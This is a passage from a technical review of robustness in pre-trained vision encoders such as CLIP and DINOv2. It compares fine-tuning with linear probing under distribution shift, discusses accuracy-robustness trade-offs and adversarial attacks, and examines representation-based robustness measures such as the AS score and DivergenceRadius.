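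A small example shows why that is harmful. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. The encoder computes φ(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies the result by v. After pre-training, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a head of v = 2 gives the right answer for every input. But x₂ is always zero in the task data and takes other values only after the shift.

A linear probe has to satisfy v · 1 = 2 on the task data, so v = 2, and the probe is also correct after the shift.

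Now we fine-tune both parts, starting from v = 0. Raising v reduces the error, and once v is positive, raising b₁ does too, so both grow, while b₂ does not change. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, and training stops when v · b₁ = 2, which gives b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the task data perfectly. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, however, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because the head has adapted to the enlarged b₁ and is too small for the unchanged b₂.

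| Head at the start | b₁ after fine-tuning | v after fine-tuning | Answer for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Stopping early doesn't help in this example. Starting from zero, v rises steadily to 1.25 and never reaches 2, so the prediction for the shifted input is too low throughout training. A smaller learning rate doesn't help either, because the calculation already assumes infinitely small steps. A better starting head does help. The last row shows that starting from the head found by a linear probe leaves the features intact.

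Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for linear networks. If the shifted inputs are spread equally in all directions, the square root of the mean squared error under shift is at every point of fine-tuning at least

(c/√k) · min(α, α²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε.

Here k is the number of features, and w\* is the weight vector that gives the correct answers. The quantity ε measures the error in the pre-trained features, α measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and c measures how much the features depend on directions outside the task data. With perfect features, ε is zero and a linear probe makes no error under shift, while fine-tuning from a poor head always makes some. If the features are poor, the expression can be negative, in which case the theorem gives no reason to prefer the probe.

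The proof relies on the head and the features changing together during fine-tuning. To be right on directions that the task data don't cover, the model needs a head close to its ideal value. A head that starts far from that value has to change a lot to get there, and the features along the covered directions change a lot along with it. The model must therefore be wrong on either the covered or the uncovered directions.

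Fine-tuning still has an advantage on the standard test. If the pre-trained features are slightly wrong, a probe, which trains only a head on the frozen encoder, may not be able to fit the task data exactly. Fine-tuning can correct the feature errors that are detectable in that data, and Kumar and colleagues proved that in this case it reaches a lower error on the standard test than the probe. In their model, the changes fine-tuning makes to the features can therefore both raise the standard score and worsen the result under shift.

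### Ten shifts, with the head trained first

The theory suggests a simple remedy, which is to fit a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network, starting with the probe as its head. Practitioners had sometimes done this for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with the probe alone on ten distribution shifts. They used a CLIP encoder for ImageNet and ResNet-50 encoders with several kinds of pre-training for the rest. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under shift.

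| Task data and shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-created test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs from another collection (STL) | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of the same animals | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of the same objects | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
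| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| FMoW, from North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Average, including ImageNet and its four shifts | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than the probe on the standard tests and 7 points lower under shift. DomainNet accounts for about a third of that 7-point gap. It is unusual because fine-tuning also did worse than the probe on its standard test, perhaps because it had only about 20,000 training images.

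On ImageNet, fine-tuning CLIP's encoder gave 81.7% standard accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the probe. But on ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned model scored 52.4% and the probe 70.6%. The probe was also 18 points ahead on ImageNet-A and 6 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. However, the probe is robust only in comparison with fine-tuning, since a probe on CLIP's features had already lost accuracy on these three datasets relative to zero-shot use.

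Training the head first gave the best average on both measures. Under all ten shifts, it beat ordinary fine-tuning and roughly matched or beat the probe. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues limited it to no more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. Their proof that it avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which the probe alone would be enough, so the evidence for it comes mainly from these experiments.

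They also checked whether ordinary fine-tuning had just gone on too long. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%. Developers could not choose this well in practice because they would not have labels for the shifted data.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the representations of images from the task distribution by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The first distance is larger, as predicted, but only by about 13%, while in the linear theory the features don't change at all in directions absent from the fine-tuning data. A deep network processes both kinds of image with the same weights, so fitting the task images also changes the representations of shifted ones. Training the head first reduced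 both distances to about 0.001, which fits the claim that a poor starting head causes most of the movement.

### Richer pre-training, worse results afterwards

If fine-tuning damages good features, an encoder with better features has more to lose. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (RIB stands for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) was designed to measure how much robustness survives. It uses a set of related but distinct image-classification datasets. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on one of them, test it on all the others, and repeat the procedure until each dataset has served once as the task. With n datasets, the score for fine-tuning on dataset i is

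RIᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of [accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before].

Averaging RIᵢ over all i gives one number for each combination of model and fine-tuning method. This number is the relative robustness defined earlier, averaged over many shifts and not corrected for standard accuracy. A negative value means that fine-tuning on one dataset made the model worse on the others, on average.

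Fine-tuning generally reduced robustness, and it turned the models with the richest pre-training from the most robust into the least robust. Having more robustness to lose can explain why these models lost more, but not why they ended up behind the others. For example, if one model falls from 65% to 60%, a model that falls from 75% to 65% has lost more but is still ahead, while a model that falls from 75% to 55% is now behind.

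The latest version of the paper narrows the finding to CLIP models, including versions that had already had some fine-tuning. The collapse gets worse with scale, and the supervised models in the comparison don't show it. This makes it hard to blame rich data alone, because CLIP models also differ from the supervised ones in their training objective.

Other experiments have not found this reversal. In the tests by Andreassen and colleagues, larger pre-training sets led to higher peaks of ρ during fine-tuning. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on camera-trap photographs, all fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet. A richer pre-training set therefore doesn't always make the final model less robust, but a developer can't assume that the encoder with the best zero-shot results will still be the best after fine-tuning.

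The benchmark also included methods from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. Learning without forgetting penalises departures from the original model's outputs on the new images. Both preserved robustness better than ordinary fine-tuning.

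This does not contradict the failed attempt to preserve ρ by mixing in ImageNet pictures, because the two experiments measured different things. A method that limits how far the network moves can improve the benchmark's score by preventing a fall in accuracy on other datasets. It may still not keep the model above the baseline for its standard accuracy, which is what ρ requires. The experiment with mixed-in pictures also used a small network and a mild shift, and there was no fall in accuracy to prevent.

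### When fine-tuning helps under shift

Fine-tuning tends to help when the new data closely resemble the task data. It beat the linear probe by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by about 2 on ImageNetV2. These were the only two of the ten shifts on which fine-tuning did better, and in both cases the researchers had tried to reproduce the original test set. Such data vary in few directions that the task data don't cover, so what the encoder learns from the task mostly still applies.

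Fine-tuning can also help when the pre-trained features are poor. Kumar and colleagues found that it could overtake the probe under a larger shift if they replaced the encoder with one from an earlier, weaker version of the same pre-training method. A frozen encoder limits what any head can do, so when its features are poor, the benefit of improving them can outweigh the distortion from fine-tuning.

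For specialised images, some training on the task may be unavoidable. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was close to chance on the tumour slides of Camelyon17, while a probe on the same encoder reached 77% at the unseen hospital. Zero-shot CLIP kept all of its original robustness, but this was of little use because it could barely do the task.

In most of these studies, pre-trained models also do better than models trained from scratch. Kumar and colleagues report that both fine-tuning and linear probing gave better results than a network without pre-training. A hospital with enough labelled slides might therefore do well to fine-tune a foundation model, even if the result is less robust than the same encoder with φ frozen. It could also fit a linear probe, which takes little compute, and compare the two models on slides from a hospital left out of the training data,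 since the standard test alone would usually favour fine-tuning.

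## Does robustness to natural shifts extend to corruptions and adversarial inputs?

Studies that tested the same models on natural, synthetic and adversarial shifts have mostly found that robustness to one kind carries over poorly to the others. For example, a model's accuracy on slides from a hospital left out of its training data, a natural shift, gives little idea of how it would handle slides that are badly out of focus or an image that someone has altered to produce a false diagnosis.

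### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear model that computes the score w·x + b and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. An attacker may change each input value by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it falls by

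ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose these range from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.001, and ε is 4/255, or about 1.6% of the range. Changing one value by ε typically moves the score by less than 0.00002, but changing every value in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 2.4. An image that the model classified correctly with a score of 2 now scores −0.4, and the model gets it wrong.

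Random noise of the same size does far less harm. If every weight has size 0.001 and each input value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.006. The attack moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far, so a test with random noise can easily miss this weakness.

Over such short distances, deep networks are often close enough to linear for the same approach to work. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves every value in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in several of the studies below, repeats this in small steps while staying within ε of the original image.

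### Accuracy from many weak features

Spreading small weights over many inputs makes a model fragile, but it can be the best way to raise standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which the most accurate classifiers are always fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

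With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average easily beats one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

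Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this task can have both advantages. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p and a classifier's standard accuracy is 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

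The factor of 19 arises because an attacker can make two kinds of examples indistinguishable. If the attacker reverses the weak features of a positive example whose strong feature is correct, it looks exactly like an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. To exceed 95% standard accuracy, it has to follow the weak features in some of these cases. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, while the attacker can produce identical inputs from the other 95%, which is 19 times as much data.

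This limit comes from the distribution itself, so more training data can't remove it. The weak features are also not spurious in the sense used earlier, because they may predict the label slightly but reliably at every hospital until someone deliberately changes them. Natural test sets, however varied, may therefore never reveal that a model depends on them.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained linear classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits, and those that used only the features most predictive of the label were fairly robust without special training. Adding less predictive features raised standard accuracy but reduced robustness. They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss. This sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, but it reduced accuracy when they trained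 on the full datasets, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and reported that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. It warned against pursuing accuracy alone.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The proof depends on the two classes overlapping, so that a small change can turn an example of one class into a plausible example of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, while published attacks usually change each value by at most 0.031. After excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy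 images, they found that the separation was at least three times the usual attack size in all four datasets.

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any attack smaller than r by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Such an attack leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification and results from current training methods.

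The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Building it requires knowing every possible image of every class. Separation is also easy to satisfy, because a large difference in one pixel is enough to put two photographs far apart. If the photographs were labeled at random, nearly all of them would still be as well separated, but no model could learn to predict those labels for new images. Yang and colleagues note that measurements on a finite dataset don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution it was drawn from.

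The networks they trained show how much the tradeoff varies between datasets. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes. The attacks used ten steps of PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the values in the last column further.

| Dataset (largest change per value) | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | ordinary | 99.5% | 86.0% |
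| MNIST (0.1) | adversarial | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet (0.005) | ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet (0.005) | adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.031) | ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.031) | adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unperturbed images for MNIST, but it lowered it by about 3 points on Restricted ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of its training images under attack, but fewer than half of the test images. It had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so the problem was poor generalisation to new ones.

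Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises rapid changes in the network's output. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. This left standard accuracy only 1.8 points below the 95.9% of an ordinary network without dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout was still more than 7 points below the ordinary one in standard accuracy.

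Other work suggests further reasons why a robust classifier might exist but be hard to obtain. Schmidt and colleagues describe a linear problem in which robustness requires more training examples than accuracy does, and Bubeck and colleagues describe one in which finding a robust classifier takes far more computation.

These replies weaken the claim that a model must give up robustness to gain accuracy, but they don't make standard accuracy a better guide to robustness. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.8% of the unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given dataset. They argued that existing models may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose it if training prevents them from using those features.

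### CLIP beyond natural shifts

None of the experiments so far in this section involved a foundation model. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models under seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and eleven adversarial attacks. It compared each zero-shot model with a standard ImageNet classifier of the same architecture where one was available. The table gives accuracy for two of these pairs, one using a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and the other a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

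| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons) | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | 39.2% | 26.7% | 60.1% | 43.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 20.2% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
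| Attack using only the model's outputs | 57.9% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 42.8% |
| Wrong class name written on the image | 68.7% | 22.6% | 80.1% | 45.6% |

CLIP does much better than the standard models on drawings and paintings, but worse on every synthetic and adversarial test in the table. Wang and colleagues describe the worse results as a significant drop in robustness.

CLIP seems to handle synthetic corruptions about as well as its standard accuracy would predict, whereas on many natural shifts it does much better than predicted. CLIP scored about 16 or 17 points lower than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the gap was no larger on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. A bigger convolutional CLIP model was still less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 70.7%, but slightly more accurate on ImageNet-C, at 41.4%. Wang and colleagues also say that CLIP's effective robustness on synthetic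 shifts was comparable to that of standard models.

CLIP's advantage on natural shifts was also uneven. In the vision transformer pair shown here, the standard model scored higher than CLIP on four of the seven natural test sets. Three of the four differences were under 2 points, so CLIP still lost much less accuracy relative to its own ImageNet score.

Accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker can access. With full access to the network and changes of up to 8/255, repeated gradient attacks reduced both the standard ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy or less. When both models fail almost completely, they can still be compared by the smallest change that causes an error. The median change found by DeepFool, an attack that searches for such changes, was 0.0020 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.0002 for CLIP, which is ten times smaller. An ordinary image file could not store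 either change, because its neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart.

CLIP was also clearly more vulnerable to attackers who could see only its output probabilities. It did relatively well against attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-152. In one such test, CLIP scored 52.3% and the standard ResNet-50 scored 47.9%, although CLIP's accuracy was 16 points lower without the attack. This is probably because the standard model is more similar to the ResNet-152 and so shares more of its weaknesses.

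CLIP was most vulnerable to an attack that requires no calculation. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet picture. The standard ResNet-50 predicted the written class for 0.03% of the pictures, while the CLIP version did so for 40%. On the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, CLIP predicted the written class 99% of the time. CLIP's ability to read text in images is useful for many tasks, but it also exposes CLIP to an attack that a standard classifier isn't vulnerable to.

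Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts that improved CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, but these prompts hardly changed its robustness. They suspect that CLIP did poorly on synthetic and adversarial images because its pre-training data contained few images like them. That fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data, although more images alone are unlikely to stop an attacker who tailors each change to the model.

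Wang and colleagues also argue that overlap with the training data explains part of CLIP's success on natural shifts. When they removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, which supplied some of CLIP's training data, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet. The removed images may also have been easier to recognise, so the retraining experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is better evidence. They found that close matches between training and test images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage on drawings.

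The benchmark covers only models from 2021, but the 2025 LAION-C tests suggest that newer pre-trained models can still be fragile under unfamiliar synthetic shifts.

### Attack-resistant models under natural shifts

Resistance to adversarial attacks might help with natural shifts even if the reverse isn't true. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the adversarially trained models among their 204 ImageNet classifiers.

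Video was the most favourable case. The researchers took one frame from each clip as an anchor and measured standard accuracy on the anchors. To measure accuracy under shift, they counted a clip as correct only if the model was right on every frame within ten frames of the anchor. These frames look nearly identical to a person. The test resembles an adversarial one because it takes the worst case over a set of small changes, but the changes come from ordinary movement in the scene.

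On this test, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on the video collection ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on another, YTBB-Robust. But adversarial training had lowered their standard accuracy so much that the gain was of little practical use. Among the ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The ordinary ResNet-50 was less consistent from frame to frame, but it classified the worst frame correctly more often.

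Models that were more resistant to adversarial attacks were no more robust on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Among models with extra training data or a robustness intervention, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation for corruptions such as noise and blur was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with robustness on new photographs than average robustness across all corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images gained little effective robustness on new photographs.

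ImageNet-R was an exception. One adversarially trained network, whose architecture was also modified to suppress noise in its features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on these paintings and cartoons. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it recognised more of them than the model it was based on. This may be because adversarially trained networks rely on features that correspond better to what people notice in a picture, as Tsipras and colleagues found. A cartoon usually keeps those features but loses the fine texture of a photograph. The modified architecture may also have contributed.

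### Two kinds of robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is another way to separate natural from adversarial robustness, because researchers can track both in the same model as it learns. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k using seven strategies: linear probing, full fine-tuning and five methods that train only a small number of parameters. Of these five, BitFit changes only the constant terms that each layer adds to its outputs, and Compacter inserts small trainable modules between existing layers.

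They measured accuracy under attack on five datasets and accuracy under natural shifts on a sixth, DomainNet. The attack was PGD with a limit of 1/255, so each pixel value could change by at most one brightness level.

On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, standard accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps for several of the strategies. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to apply its pre-trained features to the task, which improves both measures, and later gains its last points of standard accuracy from fragile features in the new data.

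In the fine-tuning experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness also rose and then faded, but accuracy under natural shift kept improving. Here accuracy under attack itself fell, so the finished model was more vulnerable than an earlier version. Stopping training early would be a poor defence, because three quarters of the attacks succeeded even at the peak.

The decline was mildest on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all have counterparts in the pre-training data, and steeper on datasets that require fine distinctions, such as one of 200 bird species. The fine-tuning strategy also mattered. For each strategy, Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of standard accuracy and accuracy under attack reached during training, then computed the area under the curve. BitFit had the largest area on CIFAR-10 (0.21, against 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing),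 and Compacter had the largest on the bird dataset (0.15, against 0.09 for full fine-tuning and 0.08 for linear probing).

Linear probing scored low even though it leaves the encoder unchanged. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, keeping the pre-trained features intact protected accuracy under many natural shifts. It gave no comparable protection against attacks here, presumably because this encoder had never learned to resist them.

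Accuracy under natural shift behaved differently. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one of DomainNet's six styles, such as clip art or photographs, and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the other styles rose with standard accuracy but levelled off at a lower value. Both declined slightly late in training, which the researchers attributed to ordinary overfitting.

This result comes from one encoder and one collection of shifted images, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Full fine-tuning reached 73% on the other styles and linear probing 61%, whereas Kumar and colleagues found linear probing 24 points ahead when they trained on DomainNet's sketches. The encoders and training sets differed, which may explain the reversal. Li and colleagues also report better transfer from infographics and quick drawings than from photographs, although Wenzel and colleagues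 found that every model transferred poorly from infographics to quick drawings.

The study also has no baseline from other models, so it can't show whether effective robustness changed during fine-tuning. Its comparison of the two trends is still useful to a developer who monitors only standard accuracy and accuracy under natural shift. In these experiments, both measures would have seemed to settle at a good level while accuracy under attack fell by more than half.

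## Can robustness be measured in the representation, before any task is chosen?

A team that adapts a foundation model can test it on its own task, under natural shifts and under attack. The company that trains the encoder can't do this for its users, because most of their tasks don't exist yet when it releases the model. Even 50 tasks and 20 kinds of shift would require 1,000 tests, each with labelled data. A score for the encoder alone would need no task labels, and a bad score could be a warning to everyone who builds on that encoder. Researchers have tried to compute such a score from how far the representation moves when the input changes, from artificial data, and from the encoder's weights.

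### How far can the representation move safely?

Suppose a linear head assigns the input x to class y, and let the margin mⱼ be the lead of y's score over that of a rival class j. As noted earlier, moving the representation by a distance d changes this lead by at most ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ · d, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The head therefore still prefers y to j as long as

d < mⱼ / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖.

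With a margin of 3 and a norm of 2, any movement shorter than 1.5 is safe. If there are more than two classes, the condition has to hold for every other class, and the runner-up doesn't always have the smallest safe distance. A third class with a margin of 5 and a norm of 5 has a safe distance of only 1.

The 1.5 is the distance from φ(x) to the boundary between the two classes. A movement of 1.6 changes the prediction if it goes straight towards the boundary, but not if it runs parallel to it. An attacker controls only the input, and may find no small change to it that moves the representation towards the boundary. The condition is therefore sufficient for the prediction to be safe, but not necessary.

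*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, which dates from 2022, proves this condition and a second theorem about the average loss. The second theorem uses what the paper calls the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score. For each of n images, an optimisation procedure searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that moves the representation furthest. The score is the average of these distances:

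AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ)‖.

For cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, the theorem implies that on any fixed set of images

average loss under attack − average loss without attack ≤ 2 · (largest ‖wⱼ‖) · AS.

A more general version covers other losses and adds a term for sampling error. If the AS score is small, the bound guarantees robustness for every linear head with moderate weights, whatever its classes. Computing AS requires images but no labels. However, the search for the worst change may miss it, and then the computed score is too low.

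### A warning that standard accuracy doesn't give

The paper tests the theorems on two adversarially trained encoders, one pre-trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. Each encoder stayed frozen while a linear probe learned one of three tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or Intel Image (photographs of scenes). The last column gives the share of test images that satisfied the margin condition.

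| Pre-training | Task | AS score | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
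| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Every image that satisfied the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't. The bound on the loss is even looser. In the first row, the bound permits an increase of about 8.6, but the attack raised the loss by 0.74.

The score worked better as a warning. The ImageNet encoder had an AS score of 1.27 on ImageNet images. Its score was more than ten times higher on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose small images had to be enlarged to ImageNet's resolution. The probes for these two datasets had good standard accuracy but lost most or all of it under attack. The score depends on a task's images but not its labels, so a developer could have computed it before labelling any images for either task.

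The AS score is less suitable for comparing encoders. On Intel Image, the ImageNet encoder had a higher score than the CIFAR-100 encoder (2.75 against 1.05), yet its probe lost 6 points under attack while the CIFAR-100 encoder's probe lost 22. One reason is that representations have no common scale. Multiplying φ by 10 and dividing W by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged but make the AS score ten times higher. The probe on the ImageNet encoder had smaller weights, and multiplying each score by the largest weight norm gives similar values, 3.9 and 3.3. But this correction requires the probe's weights, which exist only once there is a task.

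Smaller weights also helped directly. Penalizing large weights in the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 encoder cut the attack's increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46, although the encoder and its AS score were the same.

The AS score of the pre-trained encoder did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which replaces φ. The CIFAR-100 encoder had its best (lowest) score on CIFAR-10, yet it kept only 3.9% accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning. The ImageNet encoder had its worst (highest) score on Fashion-MNIST, but fitting the head first and then fine-tuning gave 73.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for the probe alone. The paper suggests that a high score may indicate when an encoder needs fine-tuning, but six combinations of encoder and task are too few to establish this.

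### DivergenceRadius and everyday edits

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, avoid the problem of scale by using representations of length one. They study ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, instead of attacks. To compute their measure, DivergenceRadius, they apply an edit to an image at several strengths and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of the original and all the edited versions. The radius is 0 if the edits don't change the representation and 1 if they scatter it evenly around the sphere.

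Liu and colleagues chose DivergenceRadius because it has five properties they consider desirable. For example, allowing a wider range of edits can never make the encoder look more robust. A simpler measure, based on the largest angle between any two representations, has four of the five. Three vectors spaced 120° apart in a plane are spread as evenly as possible, but the simpler measure gives them 0.75, while DivergenceRadius gives them 1. Such extreme scatter didn't occur in their experiments, so the simpler measure led to the same findings.

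The margin condition shows why a small radius can matter. In the earlier CLIP example, an image had a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a banana" and 0.25 to "a photo of a lemon". If the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart, and the safe distance for the image is 0.03/0.63, or about 0.05. For one large CLIP encoder, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084. With that radius, at least one compressed version lies between 0.084 and 0.168 from the original, which is beyond the safe distance. Most movements of this size still don't change the prediction, and compression lowered that encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 68.4% to 65.1%.

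The researchers compared four CLIP encoders and two versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, under nine kinds of image edit. Vision transformers had smaller radii than convolutional networks of similar size. Larger CLIP encoders were mostly less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller. When CLIP and DINOv2 encoders were the same size, which one was more stable depended on the edit. DINOv2's radius was 0.038 under JPEG compression, less than half of CLIP's, but 0.146 under out-of-focus blur, compared with 0.108 for CLIP. So these encoders can't be ranked in a single order of robustness, even before anyone chooses a task.

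Accuracy on edited images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. Liu and colleagues fitted such a line on half of the images, and it predicted accuracy on the other half with little error. Each line compares different images for one classifier, so it can show which images are most at risk with that classifier, but not whether an encoder with a smaller average radius would produce a better classifier. Fitting the line also requires labels for the task.

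The match is also imperfect across edits. For the CLIP encoder used in the zero-shot test on ImageNet, out-of-focus blur produced the largest radius, but a blur resembling frosted glass lowered accuracy more (by 9.4 points, compared with 8.3 for out-of-focus blur).

### An artificial task

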